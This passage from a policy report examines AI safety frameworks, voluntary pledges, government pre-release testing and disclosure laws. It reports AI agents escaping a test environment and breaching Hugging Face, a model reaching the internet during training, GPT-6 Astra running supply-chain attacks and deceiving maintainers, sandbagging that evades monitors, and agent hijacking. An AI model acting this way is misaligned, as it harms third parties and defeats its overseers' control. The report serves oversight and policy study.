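The framework seems to have made a difference here, because it led OpenAI to tighten security around a model it had not yet released. But OpenAI chose the tests, interpreted the results and decided that its own safeguards were good enough. It published Astra's refusal rate in its tests, but not the lowest rate it would have accepted.

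According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the overall level of risk does not rise. A competitor's release could therefore lead OpenAI to weaken its own safeguards.

### Whether companies kept their pledges

The first prominent pledges were broader than the frameworks. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made commitments to the White House. They promised security testing done partly by independent experts, ways for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, watermarks on AI-generated images, and public reports on their models' flaws, as the journalists O'Brien and Miller reported. The Biden administration presented the commitments as a stopgap while it sought laws from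 Congress.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that eventually signed, using a rubric based on eight of these commitments. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, while the average was only a little over half. On the security of model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores depend on what each company had disclosed, so a company that guarded its weights well without disclosing how would also get zero. Even so, outsiders have little reason to be confident in a pledge they cannot check.

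At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR found only 12 published frameworks in December 2025, so at least eight of the 20 companies had not kept the promise.

It is harder to establish whether a company follows its framework than whether it has one. In February 2026, safety experts claimed that OpenAI had broken its own rules by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model treated as High for cybersecurity, without required safeguards against misaligned behavior. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said the model had not demonstrated. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) recalls the dispute, which ended without a ruling because nobody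 outside OpenAI had the authority to make one.

A company can also revise a promise shortly before it would apply. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two examples:

- In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard in its ASL-3 safeguards, a package aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic activated the safeguards that same month.
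- On May 26, 2026, it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In June it judged that Mythos 5 fell short of that threshold.

Anthropic explained both changes, and its reason for the first is sound. It thought attackers were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a model than by stealing it. But a company that can rewrite a standard just before having to meet it will rarely be caught breaking it. Outsiders know about these revisions only because Anthropic publishes a log of them, which is to its credit.

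### Anthropic's change to its promise to pause

Anthropic's earlier framework committed the company not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only with the matching safeguards in place. But if it could not apply them immediately, it promised to reduce the risk to acceptable levels in the meantime.

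Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter measures are now mostly recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow them if its competitors don't.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The evidence was also less clear than the company had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not strong enough to prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that better models were available by the time they finished.

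Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but the US federal government mostly hadn't. Finally, some safeguards were more than any single company could achieve alone. The research organization RAND had described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but decided this would defeat their purpose.

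The current version, from July 2026, still contains promises to delay development and deployment, but they apply only to models that Anthropic calls "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has dramatically accelerated AI progress. With such a model, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations:

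- It has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- All competitors with comparable models can make such an argument, and Anthropic's own precautions are weaker than theirs.

Neither situation includes a close race against a careless rival, where a promise to wait would be most valuable and require the greatest sacrifice. The promises also don't apply to a model merely because it could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic plans to keep its protections against known chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now, whatever its competitors do. It has no capability threshold for cyberattacks, although it withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of the risk of such attacks.

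In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it might still pause in other circumstances, and under the policy it would "strongly consider" doing so. This is weaker than a commitment, but the Mythos decision suggests it has some value.

In exchange, the public gets more information. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous, both the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the report. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. This requirement did not yet apply to Anthropic's models in February. Since April, the trust has also been able to request an outside review. A third party checks roughly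 once a year whether Anthropic has followed its procedures, but does not assess whether its decisions were sound.

Anthropic's reasoning is plausible, but any company that wanted to keep racing could make the same argument. The company acknowledged that no competitor had yet forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind, so it withdrew the promise before finding out how keeping it would affect the company. But a pledge that a company expects to break may be worse than none, because governments might rely on it. Anthropic thinks the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for their models' safety, and whether that case is good enough.

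### The limits on cooperation between rivals

If developers can't safely wait alone, they could try to agree to wait. The Frontier Model Forum already gives some of them a place to cooperate. In March 2025, it announced that its members had agreed to share information voluntarily, but Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details about how this works. Felstead listed the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

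This kind of sharing can be very useful against misuse. If criminals discover wording that gets past one company's refusals, a quick warning lets the others test the same wording on their own models. Developers can also test each other's models, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in a 2025 pilot. Neither requires a company to hold back a product.

An agreement to delay releases is legally much riskier. In the invented example of two developers with similar models, both earned more by waiting together than by releasing immediately. Agreeing to wait could end what a safety researcher would see as a race, but an antitrust lawyer would see two competitors increasing their profits by jointly keeping a product off the market. Felstead lists such restrictions on output among the main antitrust concerns, along with fixing prices, dividing up markets and sharing commercially sensitive information.

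Felstead points out that the possibility of an antitrust case may discourage companies from cooperating on safety, even if they would win. Anthropic asked US regulators in 2024 to explain which kinds of safety cooperation the law allows. Until that year, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had joint guidelines that recognized the benefits of some collaboration between competitors. Felstead suggests that Congress could protect safety cooperation by adapting existing laws on information sharing and joint research, or that regulators could issue new guidance.

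Warnings about attacks should be fairly easy to protect. Protecting joint pauses would need more care, because companies could use a supposed safety pause to keep out a new competitor or raise prices. A government could instead impose the same delay on all companies, so they wouldn't need to agree on one.

OpenAI has come closer to asking for this. On November 30, 2026, it called for developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, partly so that careful companies would not lose business, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026). The proposal was mainly about keeping superintelligent systems under human control, but companies that guard against misuse face the same commercial problem.

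### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, then disclosed it. The following week, OpenAI reported that the agents were its own. It had been testing the hacking ability of several models internally, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, and had reduced their tendency to refuse cyber requests. The agents got out of their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their assigned tasks.

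Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the attack was unauthorized action rather than misuse. It shows that the models could break into a real company's systems. Someone who stole such a model and removed its refusals might be able to use that ability against a target of their choice. The attack provides no evidence about what a malicious customer could have obtained from OpenAI's public products, which had stronger safeguards.

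The incident reveals more about how well a developer supervises itself. OpenAI had been monitoring its training runs and internal use of frontier models, which it considered the highest risks, but not every test in which a model could use tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the model that escaped was not monitored at all. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system, the system raised an alert at the point in the recording about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

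OpenAI could therefore probably have stopped the attack with a measure it was able to introduce within weeks. It had the expertise but had not thought the measure necessary for this kind of test. An outside inspector might have made the same mistake, but would have had less reason to accept the gap without a research deadline to meet.

The incident also revived the argument about GPT-5.3-Codex. The agents had reportedly worked independently for days, which seems to meet the condition OpenAI cited in February when explaining why its extra safeguards did not apply. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

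### The pauses that companies chose

OpenAI responded to the breach faster than a legislature could have. It immediately stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run did not restart until August 28.

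OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models did. The first stage examines a model's internal activity at every token, and more powerful systems then investigate anything suspicious. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. Few governments could have designed such a system in a month, or known enough about OpenAI's computers to require it.

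On September 20, an OpenAI model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. The company's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company also built a control that can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds.

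Companies will evidently sometimes accept delays and costs that no law requires. Anthropic also found that it built better classifiers against chemical and biological weapons because it needed them to meet the standard in its own framework. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic publishing its own. For safeguards that a single company can build at a reasonable cost, self-regulation has worked better than a simple model of competition would predict.

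But OpenAI's longest interruptions followed serious failures, mainly models acting without permission, and the company decided for itself when to resume. A developer has its own reasons to stop a model from escaping, since an escape may cause a scandal or damage the developer's systems. It has less reason to pay for safeguards against a customer who quietly uses a model to attack someone else. The restrictions on Mythos Preview and Astra are better evidence on misuse. In both cases, the company could still offer the restricted abilities to vetted organizations, so it gave up less than it would have by shelving the model.

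### The White House accord

The Trump administration chose to build on self-regulation. On September 29, 2026, the president and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which both have frontier safety frameworks, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

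The two-page accord commits each company to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
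3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements and sets no penalty for a company that ignores it. A company that falsely claimed to comply might still face an action for deception under existing law. The accord does acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

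On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reported. On December 3, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies, with SpaceX attending in place of xAI, and agreed the first deadlines, according to CNA:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for introducing internal controls |
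| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Outsiders will be able to check whether each company has hired an auditor by the end of December. It will take longer to find out whether the auditors do anything useful, because the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to develop standards together. An auditor that depends on a developer for its fees and its access to models may hesitate to criticize it, and the accord does not require anyone to publish the auditor's findings.

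The accord probably means the most new work for the companies that had done the least. OpenAI already has a safety committee and an internal advisory group, and Anthropic publishes Risk Reports and commissions a review of its procedures. For these two companies, the main addition may be an auditor that checks whether the controls work.

The accord covers misuse more narrowly than a good framework would. Its first layer includes cyber, biological and chemical threats, but none of its four layers mentions vetting users or protecting model weights from theft. A company could therefore meet every deadline and still sell a dangerous capability to customers it hasn't vetted. The process due by December 31 is mainly meant to keep models from entering systems in unexpected ways.

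## Government testing before release

The auditors that companies hire under the White House accord will depend on those companies for their fees. A government tester needs no fee from the developer and can call on people with classified knowledge. But it still needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, since developers' agreements with CAISI and UK AISI are voluntary.

### The steps of a voluntary evaluation

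CAISI's first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from 2024 and continue under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements also provide for tests after release, joint research and work in classified settings. CAISI had renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, so the terms can evidently change with the government's priorities.

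Once an agreement is in place, the developer gives the testers access to a model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. With the safeguards on, refusals could hide an ability that someone might still use by stealing the model or finding a new way around the refusals. CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across the government who can take part in evaluations, since a weapons specialist might recognize a dangerous answer that a computer scientist would miss.

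The testers then try to measure what the model can do. In its cyber tests, UK AISI normally switches off the developer's classifiers and gives the model internet access, so that it can download tools as a human attacker would. In one 2026 evaluation, UK AISI told agents to attack three connected simulated environments and retrieve a piece of hidden text, but some agents went beyond the simulation. OpenAI reports that two of the 19 incidents of this kind involved its GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another developer's models. AISI said that no model had escaped from a closed environment, because it had deliberately allowed internet access. It also said that it had notified GitHub, the software platform that agents had accessed.

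These were unauthorized actions rather than misuse, but they show that a realistic test of a strong model can itself be dangerous. In October 2026, CAISI, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents during training and evaluation. They include notifying the government and confirming containment before agents resume work, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

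Safeguard tests check whether someone can get a dangerous ability out of a model while its protections are on. The testers act as attackers and look mainly for a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting around the model's safety rules. For example, they can take a weapons question that the model refuses and keep rewording it until the model answers or they run out of time.

Finally, the testers report to the developer, which may retrain the model, add a filter, restrict access or delay the release. The developer may also decide that the finding is unimportant and change nothing. NIST describes the aim as "voluntary product improvements".

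### What testers found and what developers changed

The most detailed American example comes from OpenAI, whose *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can browse websites and use a computer for its user. CAISI found two new security flaws, but at first thought the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that take over an agent's behavior. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computers available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

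OpenAI credits this kind of cooperation with real security improvements and quick fixes. The cooperation is good evidence that government testers can find problems a developer has missed, but weaker evidence for testing before release, because CAISI used its early access mainly to learn how the product worked and attacked it after the launch.

The time UK AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, about a 40-fold increase, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The institute helps companies strengthen their safeguards, but developers also have their own reasons to do so, and nobody has measured how much of the improvement is due to the institute's work. The institute still found weaknesses in every system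 it tested, and needing several hours of skilled work would hardly deter a state hacking group, though it would put off a casual criminal.

In September 2026, UK AISI published results from its tests of whether a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra would carry out supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people later install. UK AISI ran the tests in a simulation with the cyber classifiers off, and the targets were outside the scope of the task. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

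Astra invented identities to deceive software developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and put malicious code into open-source projects. It often asked for permission first and got an automated reply to use its best judgment. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automated. UK AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits clearer, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

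OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model's release on September 3, gave a more favorable account. OpenAI found that Astra stayed within its authorized scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol and drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, found the generational comparison in OpenAI's launch announcement unintentionally comical. Both sets of results could be accurate, since a model may behave better on ordinary programming work and worse in a situation that resembles an earlier incident, which is what UK AISI tested. Outside testing is useful partly because outside testers choose different situations from the developer's.

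UK AISI's main reservation was that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. The institute thought the model might attempt the same thing in the real world. It noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block the behavior, and suggested that isolation and monitoring might also be needed. OpenAI had launched Astra with monitoring of all its tool use, but the system card attributes this to the company's experience running the model internally, so it can't be attributed to the government's test.

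UK AISI's later Zero Energy tests are more directly relevant to misuse than the Astra study, which is about unauthorized action. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release but published the results on December 1, about two weeks after OpenAI released the model, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI said the released version had stricter safeguards against risky cyber requests and that wider access required an additional security review.

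UK AISI gave the findings to the prime minister before he made a statement about keeping AI under human control, and the NCSC used them to write advice. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it told organizations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, and to take old systems offline if nobody could scan, patch or monitor them properly. The NCSC acknowledged that none of this was new, but a hospital can act on such a warning even if OpenAI changes nothing in its model.

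### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The commerce secretary had designated CAISI the industry's main point of contact for testing commercial AI. But on June 2, 2026, less than a month after CAISI announced the new agreements, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the leading roles to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, became one of several parties for them to consult.

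Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' advanced cyber capabilities and to determine the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that determination in consultation with the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. The agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see why its model qualified or not.

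The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could:

- ask the government whether a model under development qualifies as a covered frontier model
- let officials examine a covered model early, starting at most 30 days ahead of its planned release to "other trusted partners", with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will get early access, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

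The section's last clause bars officials from using the section as authority to require a license, preclearance or permit for new models, but it doesn't take away their powers under other laws. Ten days after signing the order, the administration used export controls against Anthropic's newest models.

### A hypothetical model from January to April

Suppose a developer has a closed-weight model almost ready at the start of 2027 and decides to take part. Its calendar might look like this:

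| Date | Step | What the order provides |
|---|---|---|
| January 4 | The developer asks whether the model qualifies | The developer may ask but doesn't have to |
| January 18 | The NSA director designates it a covered frontier model | No deadline for the decision |
| February 1 | The developer gives the government access | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| February 1 to March 2 | Agencies test the model, and the two sides choose trusted partners | A joint choice, with no stated criteria |
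| March 3 | The partners, perhaps including a power company, get the model | No minimum or maximum length for this stage |
| April 5 | The developer releases the model to the public | No approval needed |

On February 20 the testers discover that a short addition to a request gets past the model's refusals and produces working attacks. They tell the developer, which could postpone every later date while it fixes the problem. It could also let the partners start on March 3, as planned, and use the next month to strengthen the public version. Or it could keep both dates and release the model as it is. Under the order, the developer faces no penalty for any of these choices.

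The developer also decides how much time the testers get. If it had waited until February 26 to provide access, the testers would have had five days, which still fits "up to 30". The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. A developer that planned to skip the partner stage would have no obvious date to count from.

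A model that gave substantial help with biological weapons but was mediocre at hacking would not enter this process, because the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. CAISI could still test it under its own agreement with the developer.

### The unpublished framework

In late July it was still unclear how the review would work, what would count as a frontier model and whether the process would really be voluntary (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*). The White House said it had met the August 1 deadline, but would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

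On August 4, officials reviewed the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of what the public knows comes from unnamed people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to Axios. In Axios' *Scoop*, they said the framework covers only closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. Companies with less advanced systems would probably be left out. During the government's 30-day review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials from various parts of the administration would take part.

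The framework leaves out open models and explicitly places no restriction on them after release. This gap is odd because testing before release matters most for a model that its developer cannot recall. Open models' weaker cyber abilities make the gap less serious for now.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. A late version is more like the one customers will get, so the test results are more relevant. But the developer then has less time to act on them, and retraining a model just before launch is expensive.

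More than a month later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished. On October 9, the Federation of American Scientists could still find no public definition of a covered frontier model. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring interpreted the September accord as a shift from government scrutiny toward self-policing. When officials met the accord's signatories on December 3, the milestones they announced concerned internal controls and outside auditors, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

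The accord did not revoke the order, and a company can follow both. It is unclear whether any developer has put a model through the August framework, or whether officials have changed it since. The government did deal with developers over particular models before the framework was ready. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 on July 9, and that Google gave it early access to a cyber model called 3.5 Flash Cyber. Officials can therefore get access without a published procedure, though a reluctant company might not give it to them.

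### Coordinated disclosure of dangerous capabilities

Testing can also help people who have no influence over the developer, if someone warns them in time. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a system for giving such warnings. It is loosely based on a practice in computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. In the proposed system, the researcher reports something a model can do, such as finding flaws in the equipment that controls a water plant.

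The proposal has three roles. A *finder*, such as a developer or an independent researcher, discovers a dual-use capability and reports it. A *coordinator* within the US government, assigned by Congress, receives the reports and passes the important ones to *defenders*, who act on them. Defenders include working groups of government agencies, each with a lead agency, and AI companies, suppliers of computing power, and others in the private sector.

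Government agencies can assess the danger from a dual-use capability and repair weak points in society, developers can reduce the immediate risk, and computing providers can tighten security, keep records and help with enforcement. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' examples, a developer finds an offensive cyber capability before deployment, and the government and developers use the same capability to protect critical infrastructure. In the other, improvements to an open-source biological design tool make it meaningfully better at designing pathogens. Blocking a release would be little use by then, but the government could track progress in the field and gradually prepare countermeasures.

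O'Brien and colleagues identified four gaps in the 2024 arrangements: evaluations were not robust, people who found dangerous capabilities had reasons not to report them, the government struggled to use the reports it got, and no agency was clearly responsible for some of the risks. Many of the experts they interviewed also thought that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. As a result, a company afraid of liability might send in more reports than the coordinator could handle, while another might stay silent because it was unsure that the law would protect it. The proposal therefore called for stronger reporting requirements and clearer legal protection. When it appeared, it could build on a reporting duty in Biden's 2023 executive order, but Trump revoked that order seven months later.

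Executive Order 14409 partly resembles this system, with the developer as finder, the government as coordinator and the trusted partners as defenders. But it covers only cyber capabilities, and its process starts when a developer volunteers. It would not help an independent researcher who discovered a dangerous ability in a released model.

Britain's handling of the Zero Energy results is closer to a working example. UK AISI found the capability, and the NCSC told organizations how to prepare. However, the NCSC's general advice came two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale. Under the 2024 proposal, the warning would have reached the main defenders before the capability became public.

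### What testers can miss in 30 days

Thirty days is enough for some tests and much too short for others. The median Zero Energy run by GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours, so twelve runs would take about three weeks one after another, and far less in parallel. But UK AISI needed five months to build the simulation. Testers on a 30-day schedule can use only tests they have prepared in advance, which may be too easy or measure the wrong ability. A biology trial like Hong and colleagues', with eight weeks of laboratory work, wouldn't fit.

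Even a suitable test can miss rare behavior, which an attacker can keep trying to produce for months after the release. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the unauthorized supply-chain attack in 6.3 percent of runs. If runs are independent, a tester who tries ten times has about a 52 percent chance of never seeing the attack, and one who tries 50 times has about a 4 percent chance.

Testers may also fail to bring out an ability that a model has. According to Engadget, UK AISI regards its Zero Energy results as a minimum and thinks the models are probably more capable. A model may also deliberately do badly on an evaluation. OpenAI found that Astra could do this without its monitors noticing when OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring. Nobody has shown that Astra does this without instructions, but a tester who relies on a low score should want some evidence that the model was trying.

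Testing methods are also in short supply. Sayash Kapoor pointed out in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that older tests check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and would miss a serious mistake along the way. A test that counts only successful break-ins could likewise miss an agent that failed but came very close.

CAISI, the American testing center, receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. It lost two directors in 2026, one within days of being hired and the other after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political pressure could alter or mute its findings, while others think being closer to the president might bring it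 more money and influence.

The most obvious weakness of a voluntary scheme is still that a major developer can decline to take part. Testers also have no power of their own to stop a release, however alarming the result. This may have one advantage, since a developer has less reason to hide a problem from a tester that cannot block its product. The advantage shrinks if the testers report to officials who can block it. After June's export controls, a developer with a worrying model might reasonably wonder what the government would do with the results.

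Voluntary testing is most useful when both the government and the developer want to find problems, as they did with ChatGPT Agent, or when the government can act on the results without the developer. It is least useful when a developer has decided to release a dangerous model whatever the tests find.

### The reasons for secrecy

In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Associated Press reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. Outsiders therefore can't learn how a particular model did in the center's tests, but the center still publishes on methods and invites comments on them. By October the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing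 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and in November the center asked for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

The administration has not clearly explained why the framework is secret. Some of the possible reasons for keeping parts of the process confidential are good.

Models learn from published tests, so Scale AI, which worked with CAISI on a chemistry benchmark called DualChem, keeps the test data private. It did publish overall results for about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half of the 600 dual-use questions correctly, with the best at about 67 percent, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models also answered most of the questions they had identified as potentially dual-use. These results are useful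 for planning safeguards and don't reveal the questions.

Attackers might also learn from detailed results which model to use, or which methods work against a hardened network. A hostile government could learn from a precise threshold what American defenders cannot yet withstand, and a developer might train a model to score just below that threshold. The benchmark may also have been built using classified intelligence. These are serious reasons to withhold attack methods and test questions, and perhaps the exact threshold.

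Developers also have trade secrets to protect. The Congressional Research Service notes that participating companies may face probing questions about a model's architecture and training data, and that a government store of these details would attract malicious actors. Companies would probably share less if they expected officials to publish what they shared.

None of these reasons justifies keeping the basic rules secret. A hostile hacker learns little from knowing how long a review lasts, how a developer can challenge a designation, or what qualifies a hospital as a trusted partner. But a company left out of the August meetings cannot prepare for rules it hasn't seen. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by rules that were secret and voluntary.

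UK AISI's practice suggests that a government can publish a good deal without obvious harm. The institute has published evaluations of named models, including one of GPT-5.5's cyber abilities. It has also reported how often the Astra models defeated Zero Energy and described the test's main weaknesses. Such reports let banks judge whether to spend more on security and researchers challenge the method.

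Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, made a similar argument in a letter to the White House, reproduced in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He supported the NSA's involvement but asked the government to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He wrote that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's published work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. Taylor (2026), who set up CAISI and now runs an AI company, goes further in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, calling for consistent checks against safety benchmarks that are public and interpretable. Public benchmarks would make results easier to check, but developers could train for them, so private tests would still be needed.

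The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects mainly that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations. These centers already have secure facilities, don't depend on developers for money, and could do the work without publishing anything classified. Government officials would keep the final decision, and NIST would separately publish the criteria for trusted partners. The extra assessment would cost money and take up time, which is scarce in a 30-day review, but NIST could publish the criteria without delaying any test.

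## Laws that require disclosure and audits

A developer can decline a voluntary government test, and if it accepts, the public may never see the results. Several legislatures have responded by requiring some disclosure. Laws in California, New York and Illinois all require the developers they cover to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents, and let employees raise concerns. A developer that lies, fails to make a required disclosure or violates its own framework risks a fine.

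Under all three laws, the developer, not a government official, decides whether a model is safe to release, following a framework it wrote itself. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California's law as an attempt to make companies publicly accountable for their voluntary commitments by requiring disclosure rather than limiting what models can do. This approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which summed it up as "trust but verify". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* sees signs of a consensus emerging around published safety frameworks, and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

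### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For example, if a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training run and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies.

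Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. These companies have to publish a framework covering ten subjects, including how they set capability thresholds, choose safeguards, use outside assessors and protect unreleased weights. They also have several deadlines to meet:

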